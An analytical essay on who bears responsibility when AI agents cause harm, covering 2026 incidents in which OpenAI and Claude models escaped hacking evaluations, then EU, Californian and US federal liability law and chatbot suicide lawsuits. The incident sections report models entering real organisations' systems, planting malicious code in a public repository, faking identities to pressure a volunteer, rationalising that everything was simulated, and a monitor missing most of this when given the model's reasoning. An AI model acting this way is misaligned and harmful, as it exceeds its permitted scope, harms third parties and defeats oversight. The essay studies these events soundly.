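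These findings support OpenAI's account of the agents and the test, but they cannot confirm its account of its own decisions. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and how OpenAI responded. OpenAI had asked the researchers to consider whether the nature of the test contributed to the behaviour, and they concluded that it did. The company could redact unpublished information. Wijk and colleagues say they noted every redaction that was important to their conclusions, including one about how the research model was trained and used.

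The transcripts were also far too long for the researchers to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that its summaries may be too charitable to the agents. The evidence about the warnings in May and June and the missing monitors comes from OpenAI. These admissions go against the company's own interest, which makes them more credible than excuses would be, but nobody outside OpenAI has established whether they are complete.

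### Anthropic's first explanation

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs of its Claude models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude had entered the systems of three organisations. Irregular, an outside company that helps Anthropic test its models, had built the test environment. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of what Anthropic called a "misunderstanding" with Irregular.

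The three models behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company, assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software into a public repository, from which 15 outside systems installed it. It wrote early on that this would be wrong on the real internet, and then reasoned its way back to the view that everything was simulated.
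- An internal research model attacked a real company's systems but stopped when it recognised them as real.

Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and runs the test, and an alignment failure is behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intends. In its view, the models had acted on a false belief that was arguably reasonable. The company also contrasted Claude, which had used a connection that somebody had left open, with OpenAI's models, which had broken out of an isolated environment.

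This explanation attributes much of the cause to an environment that another firm had built. Anthropic still wrote that it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which commits it to fixing the system without settling who was at fault. In the same post, Anthropic said that both companies could have checked the connection beforehand, watched the tests as they ran and read more of the records afterwards. Anthropic had also told the models in its prompt that they had no internet access, and had set no limits on where they could look for the hidden information.

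By the end of August, Anthropic had partly changed its view. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to both a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. Anthropic had spent much of the spring strengthening its security, but admits that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those in outside partners' environments. It now asks partners to keep hacking tests off the internet by default, to verify this before each evaluation, and to confirm that the task can be solved. Prompts must also state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment that may be false.

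### Why Anthropic changed its diagnosis

On 9 September Anthropic withdrew its July interpretation and disclosed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It now attributed the models' conduct to "biased reasoning", meaning interpreting evidence selectively to justify carrying on, and "recklessness", a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. It regretted relying on what Claude had written to make strong claims in July about what Claude believed.

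Much of the new evidence came from resampling experiments. The researchers cut off the record of an incident at a chosen step, changed something the model had seen, and let the model continue from there many times to test whether the change affected its behaviour.

| Model | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to its plan | Added signs that the systems were real | It wrote that they might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but acted outside the test about as often as before (roughly 45%) |
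| Mythos 5 | Added a plain statement that the host was on the public internet | It never continued by the original route, though 22% of reruns looked for a simulated alternative |
| Mythos 5 | Added a reminder of the permitted targets | It stopped in 90% of reruns if the reminder came last, and in 40% if it came three turns earlier |
| Internal research model, at the point where it had stopped | Nothing | It stopped within ten steps in only 5.5% of reruns |
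| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice on the site that access was not permitted | It engaged with the real site in about 23% of reruns, down from about 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added an operator's note forbidding access | It never engaged with the site |

The first result weakens the July explanation most. If a false belief had caused Mythos 5's conduct, evidence against that belief should have changed what the model did, but it mostly changed what the model wrote. In another experiment, the researchers showed the outputs from the incident one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the outputs came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly concluded this at only about 1 per cent of its steps.

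In July, Anthropic was optimistic partly because its newest model had stopped when it recognised a real target. The research model's result also undermines that reason, since the reruns suggest that this may have been luck.

However, the experiments do not rule out the test environment as a cause. The original prompts contained neither a plain statement about the internet nor a clear prohibition, and adding either one changed the models' behaviour a great deal. In the January incident, the model had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task. The command to do this failed because of a fault in Anthropic's harness, and the model tried to give up seven more times before the session ended. When the researchers later offered the internal research model a working exit at the point where its target had shut down, it took the exit every time.

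Resampling has limits. Each rerun starts with a record of what the model has already done, so some of the later misconduct may continue the earlier pattern. In longer reruns, another Claude model invented the replies from outside systems, and AI graders classified most of the results. Comparisons between an edited and an unedited version are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

Anthropic's monitoring had the same weakness as its July report. One of its monitors flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, but flagged about half when Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning. An investigator who relies partly on a model's own account to attribute an incident needs other evidence to check that account against.

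### Why Mythos 5 behaved worse

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the test, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted area, and ran its models through it from the start. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system, in 82 per cent of runs. The rate was 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models, and between 12 and 39 per cent for the five other models tested.

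The absolute figures are hard to interpret because an AI auditor was actively trying to draw out bad behaviour, and models that decided the environment was fake were right. The gap between models is more informative because they all faced the same kind of test. The test alone therefore cannot explain why Mythos 5 did so much worse, and the most likely explanation is how Anthropic made it.

Anthropic could not find a single root cause. Milder forms of biased reasoning appeared in training but did not become more frequent, which suggests that training did not directly reward them. The company also suspects that models trained largely on simulated tasks may tend to assume they are in a simulation when in doubt.

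It did identify one decision that probably made things worse. Anthropic had early versions of some training exercises that taught models to respect boundaries, for instance by making a task impossible and rewarding the model only for accepting this. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these exercises and another without. The version trained without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, though the difference was within the usual variation between runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

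In a later experiment, the researchers gave a half-trained copy of the model a wider set of such exercises. The resulting model averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now says leaving the exercises out was a mistake based on imperfect information.

This is a decided risk in Luhmann's sense, because the company had two versions of the model and chose between them. That does not settle whether the choice was careless. At the time, Anthropic had weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy and little evidence that they helped. The lack of a single root cause does not make the harm an external danger either, just as an unexplained fault in a well-maintained machine does not count as an act of God.

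### A test with internet access on purpose

AISI's *Incident Report* on the British case covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. The internet connection was deliberate in this case, since the institute wanted the agents to be able to download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving the test systems and stopped the runs within about an hour.

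AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press a volunteer into approving it. The volunteer refused, and the institute has found no resulting harm. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs, so an open connection was evidently not enough to produce the misconduct.

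AISI did not blame a misunderstanding but wrote that its own design choices had, to some degree, "enabled the behaviour". It had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. According to Out-Law, the institute's technical report calls the internet access a "deliberate part" of the testing and notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. AISI explains that such instructions had not seemed clearly necessary for models with alignment training.

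That last remark shows how the parties can end up relying on one another's precautions. The institute relied on the developer's training to keep the agents within bounds, while Anthropic, in its own tests, relied on an outside firm's environment. In both cases, Mythos 5 went beyond its task.

AISI also found that some prompts had wrongly led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. This cannot be the whole explanation, since some agents misbehaved even with the instructions they needed. AISI attributes the incident partly to its own settings and the task, and partly to the agent's persistence. Its account is more convincing than Anthropic's first one because it accepts that the test environment and the model can both be causes.

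### Does blaming the model clear the developer?

Anthropic's revised diagnosis moved much of the cause from the test environment to the model. Irregular supplied the environment and Anthropic trained the model, so the revision moved the cause away from the outside partner and closer to Anthropic. It can still seem to distance the company from the break-ins, because a model that ignores evidence sounds like a separate wrongdoer, while a faulty connection is somebody's mistake.

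Both companies have also reported facts that make it harder to blame the AI system alone. OpenAI's training reinforced the cheating that preceded its incident. Anthropic had already described milder forms of both problems in system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. It also deliberately trained a model on 80 exercises that were open to cheating. This model attacked simulated outside systems, while Anthropic's ordinary models behaved much better in the same simulations. The experiment shows that training choices can produce such conduct, but not that they did so in Mythos 5.

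A developer can still reply that causing a harm is different from being to blame for it. Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misconduct this severe, and the company had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no permitted solution. This is a reasonable defence as far as training is concerned, because nobody in early 2026 could have said with confidence which exercises would make a model stop at the right moment.

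The reply is much weaker for ordinary precautions. A developer can check that a sealed environment is sealed, tell an agent which targets it may attack and watch a test while it runs, all without knowing why a model might misbehave. These precautions were all available before the incidents, and most were cheap. It is therefore easier to blame developers for their decisions about containment and monitoring than for their training decisions, even though the training decisions may explain more of the difference between Mythos 5 and the other Claude models. Whether a court would let a developer plead that the AI acted alone is a separate question.

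### The European Commission's inquiries

The European Commission is now examining the same events under the EU's AI Act, which requires makers of the most capable models to evaluate and limit the hazards those models create. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after deciding that the documents they had supplied voluntarily were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the first requests to leading developers covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. These are all arrangements that a company makes, and the security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

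The Act's exemption for research creates a legal difficulty. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the issue as whether the law covers "rogue models" that escape a test environment, a phrase that attributes the attacks to the models. Lawyers have argued that the law does not cover the incidents because they happened during testing. However, Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that people familiar with the Commission's thinking say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

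The exemption covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it fits OpenAI's research model, which accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack, better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which was a public product. The Act does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase seems to mean planned trials, and neither company planned for its tests to reach real organisations. The Commission's better argument is probably that a developer's duty to assess the risks of a model it sells includes learning from what that model, or a closely related one, does in the laboratory.

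Another argument for the exemption is practical. Developers run these tests to find hazards before release, and might test less if every discovery exposed them to a penalty. But a company can report what a model can do without letting it reach other people's systems, so it could be penalized for poor containment without being penalized for the discovery.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, after the attacks. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales, but by 6 December it had opened no formal proceedings. A spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources thought it could open proceedings that month or in January.

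## Can a developer plead that the AI acted on its own?

Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code has barred defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI "autonomously" caused the harm. Lawyers usually call the rule AB 316, after the bill that created it. It blocks less than it seems to, because a developer can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the AI did, often using the same evidence.

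### What AB 316 bars and allows

The rule applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant. If an agent damages a hospital's records, the rule covers the company that trained the model, a firm that adapted it and the customer that used it. The first version of the bill, which LegiPlex reproduces, mentioned only those who developed or used AI, so a firm that had only adapted someone else's model might have argued that it had done neither. The definition of AI is also broad. According to *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for lawmakers by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill applies to everything from search engines to frontier models.

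None of these defendants may assert that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still present any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and evidence that another person or organisation was at fault. An affirmative defence is a reason to reject a claim even if the claimant has proved it, for example that the claimant knowingly accepted the hazard. *Risks Not Assumed* (Chamberlain, 2026) argues against applying that particular defence to harms from AI, but AB 316 does not rule it out.

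The wording is slightly odd, since the claimant normally has to prove causation and foreseeability, but the legislature evidently meant to let defendants contest them. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

### Why California passed it

The legislature acted although its analysts knew of no case in which the argument had succeeded. The privacy committee's analysis calls it a theoretical defence that nobody seemed to have used in California and that would probably fail. The bill's two sponsors, the Children's Advocacy Institute and the Organization for Social Media Safety, did not want to wait for the courts to reject it. The institute pointed out that courts took 25 years to decide that Amazon's marketplace was subject to the same product liability laws as a corner shop.

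The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) does identify one company that had tried a similar defense. In 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who needed to fly to his grandmother's funeral, that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline then refused the discount because passengers had to request it before flying. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's arguments and ordered it to pay him $812.02 in damages and fees.

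That analysis quotes a news report in which the airline calls the chatbot a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". In the decision, the tribunal used those words to describe what the airline's argument amounted to. The tribunal called the argument "a remarkable submission" and said that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website.

*Moffatt* is a weak guide to cases about agents. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the case was a straightforward dispute about misleading a consumer and does not bind American courts. Air Canada had also installed the chatbot to speak to its customers, so the chatbot's answers were plainly the airline's. An agent that leaves its task and enters a stranger's network is less obviously acting for anyone.

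The technology industry opposed the bill. TechNet, a network of technology executives, first argued that it would amount to strict liability because defendants could no longer raise foreseeability, careful design or user error. By June 2025, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had a narrower complaint. They accepted the bill's aim but feared that judges would exclude any evidence about an AI system, even evidence that helped show what had caused the harm or who else was at fault. In its analysis, the Senate committee replied that claimants would still have to prove every part of their case and defendants could still present evidence in rebuttal.

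On 2 September senators put that reply into the bill by adding the paragraph on what defendants may still argue. Both organisations still opposed the bill on that date, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025). The Assembly had passed the earlier version by 70 votes to 1, and LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records no votes against the amended version in either house.

One official document describes a stronger law than the one that passed. The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), which explained the changes to members before the final vote, says the bill is meant to rule out the argument that an AI "acted unforeseeably", but it also says defendants may present evidence about foreseeability. The first statement is probably left over from an earlier document, since the privacy committee's analysis had already quoted the same sentence from one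 in May. A court would normally follow the text of the statute.

### One claim, pleaded twice

Suppose an accounting firm in Sacramento tells an agent to match a client's payments to its invoices, and an invoice from a hospital is missing. The agent finds the hospital's billing server, guesses a password and accidentally overwrites the appointment list while it searches. The hospital has to cancel two days of operations and sues the agent's developer for negligence, arguing that the developer should have prevented the agent from entering systems without permission.

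The developer first argues that nobody told the agent to enter the server, and that the agent's choice to do so broke the link between the company's conduct and the harm, as the stranger's act did in the case of the blocked washbasin. AB 316 bars this plea, so the judge should refuse to consider it. The hospital still has to prove that the developer was careless and that this carelessness caused the loss.

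The developer then drops the word "autonomous" and argues that no reasonable company would have expected an agent matching invoices to break into a server, so releasing it without tighter limits was not careless. AB 316 allows this argument and the evidence for it, which is much the same as before: logs showing that nobody gave the instruction, and engineers who explain that training does not determine a model's behaviour in every situation.

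The second plea would probably fail if the developer's own tests had shown agents guessing passwords when they got stuck. If neither its tests nor anyone else's had shown anything similar, the plea might succeed and the hospital would bear the loss. Much would depend on how the court described the harm. The developer would call it an invoice program wiping a hospital's appointments, which sounds bizarre, while the hospital would call it an agent entering a system without permission in order to finish a task. The hospital's description is better because foreseeability concerns the kind of harm rather than its details. After the break-ins of summer 2026, few developers could say they had never heard of such behaviour.

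AB 316 therefore changes the result only if the behaviour was foreseeable and a court would otherwise have treated the AI as an independent wrongdoer. There may be few such cases, because American courts often hold defendants liable for foreseeable crimes by human strangers and would probably have treated harm by software the same way. In an example from the Assembly's *Concurrence*, a company skips safety tests on navigation software for self-driving cars, and a car then speeds up at a closed road and hits a pedestrian. The pedestrian would have a good claim even without AB 316, because road closures are common and the company should have tested for them.

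The rule may matter more when a jury divides the blame. The developer can ask the jury to assign some of the fault to the accounting firm, or to the hospital for its weak password. It probably can't ask the jury to assign any to the agent, since AB 316 mentions only the fault of a "person or entity". If it could, a jury could assign half the fault to a program that has no money, and the hospital might never recover that half.

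No ruling applying AB 316 was known by early October 2026. One could come from a lawsuit that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, an advocacy group, filed against OpenAI in California on 29 September. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the group accuses OpenAI of breaking the state's computer-access law in the Hugging Face incident. The group is not seeking damages. It wants a court order barring OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The case may not test AB 316, which concerns harm to the claimant, because the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems rather than the group's.

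### The responsibility gap

*The Responsibility Gap* (2004), by the philosopher Andreas Matthias, gives the plea its best-known theoretical support. Matthias argues that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they have enough control over it, including the ability to predict what it will do. The maker of an ordinary machine decides how it works, and an operator who ignores the manual takes over the responsibility. But a machine that learns can change its behaviour in ways that neither the maker nor the operator can predict. Matthias concludes that nobody can justly be held responsible for some of what it does, and that society must either accept this gap or stop using such machines.

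A common reply is that the decision to deploy the machine closes the responsibility gap, because developers usually know that they can't predict everything an agent will do and release it anyway. Deborah Johnson adds in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that people choose how to assign responsibility for a technology, so any gap would come from their choices rather than from the technology. The reply also fits Luhmann's definition of risk, since an observer can attribute a harm to the decision to release a product even if nobody foresaw the details.

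This shows that somebody is responsible for taking a risk, but not that the risk was unreasonable. If a developer tests an agent thoroughly and the agent then does something nobody had reason to expect, a negligence claim will fail. The privacy committee asked in its analysis what recourse injured people would have if defendants could blame the AI. Under the final text, people whose injuries were unforeseeable may still have no recourse in negligence. AB 316 therefore leaves Matthias's gap open in the cases he was worried about, unless another rule, such as strict liability, fills it.

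In *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner identify a distinct "autonomy risk", the risk that software will make a harmful decision that nobody programmed or could have predicted. Teubner is a German legal theorist who draws heavily on Luhmann. They propose a rule similar to the one that makes employers pay for wrongs their employees commit at work. A firm that used a software agent would be liable if the agent behaved wrongfully, even if nobody at the firm had been careless. The agent would not need the full legal status of a person.

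Beckers and Teubner suggest different rules for two other situations. If people and software work together so closely that nobody can separate their contributions, the organisation behind them would be liable. If harm comes from many interconnected systems and no single one is to blame, a compensation fund would pay.

In the invoice case, the hospital would only have to show that the agent had done wrong, not that anyone had foreseen the break-in. That would be easy, since a human clerk who guessed a password to get into the server would also have done wrong. However, the natural defendant would be the accounting firm that gave the agent its task. It would be the developer when the developer ran the agent itself, as OpenAI did in its tests.

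The comparison with employees also creates a problem, because employers generally do not have to pay for what employees do entirely outside their jobs. In its analysis, the privacy committee asked whether owners of "rogue AI" would use the same excuse. Any rule based on the comparison would have to specify whether an agent that has left its assigned task is still at work. If it is not, defendants could again make the plea that AB 316 bars, that the AI acted on its own.

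### Crimes that require intent

AB 316 applies only to civil claims. In a criminal case the developer may not need a defence, because the prosecution must prove that the accused had the state of mind the offence requires. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. If a criminal tells an agent to break into a hospital's computers, the criminal's intent is clear. But if an agent breaks in unprompted, perhaps nobody at the developer meant to access those computers, and the agent can't be prosecuted because it is not a person.

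In *AI Gone Rogue* (August 2026), the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish wrote that no court had yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion. They think a company could still be liable under the Act's provision on reckless damage if it disables safeguards and runs a model skilled at hacking where the model can reach outside networks. This argument is less promising than it sounds, because the provision they quote applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and then recklessly causes damage. The access itself must be intentional, and a company can be reckless about where its agents might go without intending them to enter anyone's computer.

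Their two precedents share a weakness, because in both the defendant planned the access and only the damage was unplanned. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program, written to enter other people's computers, had spread through university, government and military machines. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a court allowed a claim against a carmaker that had deliberately sent a remote software update, which then damaged a car's system. In the summer's incidents, as far as anyone has shown, the developers had not planned the access either.

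A paper by Daniel Gervais and John Nay, which Lee and colleagues summarise, tries to get round the problem by separating intent from personhood. Courts already attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds, and Gervais and Nay think that they could treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and then attribute it to the people or companies behind the system. They would have courts consider five factors:

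- how far the system went beyond what a person had told it to do
- how persistently it pursued its goal
- whether its makers designed it to win users' trust
- whether anyone can explain its behaviour
- where it was in use, and whether the users were vulnerable

The first two describe the agents that attacked Hugging Face rather well. The proposal could help in civil claims that require intent, such as fraud, where AB 316 prevents the defendant from blaming the AI but does not supply the missing intent. It is harder to accept in criminal law, because a corporation's intent usually comes from a human employee, and here no employee had it. People should also know in advance what counts as a crime, and a judgment based on five loose factors gives them little warning.

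### The proposals in Congress

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, raised the problem of intent at a Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September 2026. He said existing state and federal laws might already apply to the OpenAI incident but would produce "a lot of confusing case law". According to Liu, Ohm urged lawmakers to consider strict liability for agents that cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. The subcommittee's Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, summarized the principle as "if you break it, you pay for it."

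By 1 October, Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced a bill to make operators and developers of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). The bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would amend the federal hacking law. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and had not put reasonable safeguards in place. Murphy said that executives could go to prison.

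The rule for developers does not depend on who intended the break-in. Companies that build frontier models test them for hacking skill, so they could hardly deny knowing about it, and the words "should have known" mean that skipping the tests would not excuse them. Most cases would then depend on whether the safeguards had been reasonable. A civil court can sensibly decide that, but prison is a severe penalty for failing to notice something. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), published just before the bill appeared, described Hawley's plan as covering "reckless design", which would be a higher standard. A compromise might keep the lower standard for compensation and require recklessness for a crime.

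The bill faces strong opposition within Hawley's party. Roll Call reports that most Republicans on the subcommittee stayed close to President Trump's position and stressed competition with China. The day before the hearing, the White House announced that AI executives had signed safety commitments, which Trump called "morally binding". In early October the bill was still at the first stage, and neither house of Congress had passed it.

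Two other proposals deal only with civil claims. Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, and it went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. According to Hawley's office, the bill would classify AI systems as products, so that injured people could bring product liability claims. In the House, the Democrat Lori Trahan put forward a draft called the CLAIM Act on 7 October 2026. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, which would help people and organisations that had never used the product, like the hospital in the invoice case.

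## When a user does the harm, is the developer outside it?

AB 316 stops a developer from blaming its AI, but the developer may still blame the user, usually by calling the harm "misuse". Calling it misuse attributes the harm to the user's decision, which makes it an external danger from the developer's point of view.

A company that calls a harm "misuse" usually means that the user broke its rules, which it can prove by producing its terms of use. It also implies that preventing the harm was not its job. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because the company wrote the rules itself, and a stranger whom the user injures never agreed to them.

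### When the law accepts the excuse

An intervening act usually protects whoever acted earlier from liability, but not someone who had a duty to guard against that act. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), an English case, a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief walked in and took jewellery. The decorator had to pay, even though the thief acted freely and criminally, because his duty to lock the door was meant to prevent theft.

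The House of Lords applied similar reasoning to self-harm in *Reeves v Commissioner of Police* (1999). Police officers knew that a prisoner might try to kill himself, and carelessly left him the means to do so. The police argued that his deliberate act had caused his death. The Lords rejected this argument because it would make the police's duty meaningless, since the duty existed to prevent that act. But they halved the damages because he shared the responsibility.

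American product law has a comparable rule. Carmakers used to argue that they did not intend anyone to crash their cars, so they had no duty to make crashes survivable. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a federal appeals court rejected that argument because collisions are a foreseeable part of driving. A seller can still argue that nobody would have expected the misuse, or that the user should bear part of the blame.

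### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, started using Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, and he became deeply attached to one based on a figure from *Game of Thrones*. He killed himself in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, where the founders had worked on an earlier chatbot model.

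The defendants in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* asked the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and asks only whether they would support a legal claim. In May 2025, the court allowed every claim to proceed except the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress on Garcia.

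The defendants had argued that the app was a service, while strict product liability applies only to products. Courts also generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products. A claimant who says that a violent video game inspired a killing will usually lose for this reason. The judge dealt with the problem by separating what the chatbot said from how the company had built the app. Garcia complained of four design choices:

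- the app did not confirm users' ages
- it gave users no way to report problems
- the company had programmed its characters with human mannerisms, such as stuttering
- users could not exclude indecent content

The court held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects like these. It added that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects".

A jury might have doubted that last statement. The app was rated 12 and over at the time, so checking Sewell's age would have helped only if the company had also treated teenagers differently. The mannerisms raise another difficulty, because a stutter on the screen is part of both the design and what the chatbot says.

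On negligence, the defendants argued that they owed Sewell no duty because they had no special relationship with him. Garcia conceded that he had not been in custody, unlike the prisoner in *Reeves*. The court instead based the duty on a Florida rule that applies to anyone whose activity creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" and who can control that risk. Garcia alleged that Google employees had warned years earlier that people might read too much meaning into a model's text, and that Google had refused to release the founders' earlier model for safety reasons. If so, releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. On this reasoning, the decision to release the app was enough to create a duty, regardless of what Sewell later decided.

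Commentators disagree about how much the order achieved. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats it as extending to chatbots an approach courts had already used for social media. The *Litigation Case Study* by the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns for safer technology, says the judge "pierced the corporate veil" by keeping the founders in the case. That overstates the order, because the court had only given Garcia time to gather evidence and told the founders they could raise their objection again after 90 days. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, suggests that early victories like this may offer "false hope".

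The parties in Garcia's case agreed in January 2026 to settle on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the design had caused the death.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" in their complaint. The choices they name include a memory that carried personal details from one conversation to the next, a warm and agreeable manner, and a launch schedule that they say cut safety testing short. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged more than 200 times Adam mentioned suicide, and that ChatGPT brought up the subject 1,275 times.

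In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI attributed the harm largely to Adam. PC Gamer quotes its statement that the harm came, at least in part, from his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. OpenAI's rules prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports OpenAI's claim that the chatbot had directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times. OpenAI also cited messages in which he said he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life.

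"Unforeseeable" is the most important of the five kinds of use in that list, and the hardest to defend. A company writes a rule against using its product for suicide, or builds a monitor to detect talk of suicide, because it expects some users to do these things. The rule may help OpenAI show that it took some care, but it is poor evidence that OpenAI could not have foreseen such use.

Foreseeing a harm is still different from being careless about it. If every rule in a company's terms counted as an admission, companies would write fewer rules. OpenAI's better argument is the more than 100 referrals on record, which suggest that its safeguards worked at least some of the time. The parents can reply that a referral does little good if the same conversation continues. This dispute is about whether the precautions were adequate, and calling the conduct "misuse" doesn't resolve it. OpenAI could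 also argue that Adam would have died anyway, a question of factual cause that depends on evidence about his earlier state of mind.

The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco by 1 December 2026. No verdict in the Raine case was known by then. Some of the newer claims are even harder to describe as misuse. One involves a teenager who discussed philosophy with a chatbot, using it much as its maker intended. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, the father of 15-year-old Mathias Habib describes long exchanges about the Greek idea of a flourishing life, which he believes convinced his son that a person of his character was bound to suffer.

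### The Florida State University shooting

In April 2025 a gunman killed two men at Florida State University and wounded several other people. The widow of one victim sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. She alleges that the gunman had spent months talking to ChatGPT about loneliness, suicide, extremist politics and earlier school shootings. He uploaded photographs of guns, and the chatbot identified them. He also asked when the student union was busiest, and it told him weekday lunchtimes; the attack there took place around noon.

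A student might ask about the busiest hour just to avoid a queue, so the claim depends on all the messages together. The widow says that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep conversations going when it should have interrupted them, that it failed to connect what the gunman said in different chats, and that nothing sent his messages to a human reviewer. She argues that the company could have added software to judge a user's intent and detect signs of danger as they appeared. According to Claims Journal (2026), she accuses OpenAI of designing a defective product and failing to warn the public about it.

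OpenAI said in May that ChatGPT was "not responsible for this terrible crime". It said the chatbot had given factual answers available from public sources and had not encouraged violence. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argued in its September 2026 motion to dismiss that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

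If OpenAI had no duty to warn, the complaint that it failed to alert the police or the university would fail, but the complaint that it supplied a badly designed product would remain. To decide that complaint, the court would have to ask whether a reasonable developer would have expected people to plan attacks with a chatbot, and what the developer could have done about it.

The argument that OpenAI could not have known is stronger here than it would be in Adam Raine's case, since Adam stated his intention and the gunman, on the widow's own account, mostly did not. Still, although nobody at OpenAI may have read the messages, the company decided which conversations would reach a reviewer. It is hard for the widow to say where it should have set the threshold. Plenty of people ask about guns or past massacres for homework or out of curiosity, and a low threshold would send the police to many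 of their homes. Luhmann's condition for omissions requires that it be clear what OpenAI should have done, and it is not yet clear.

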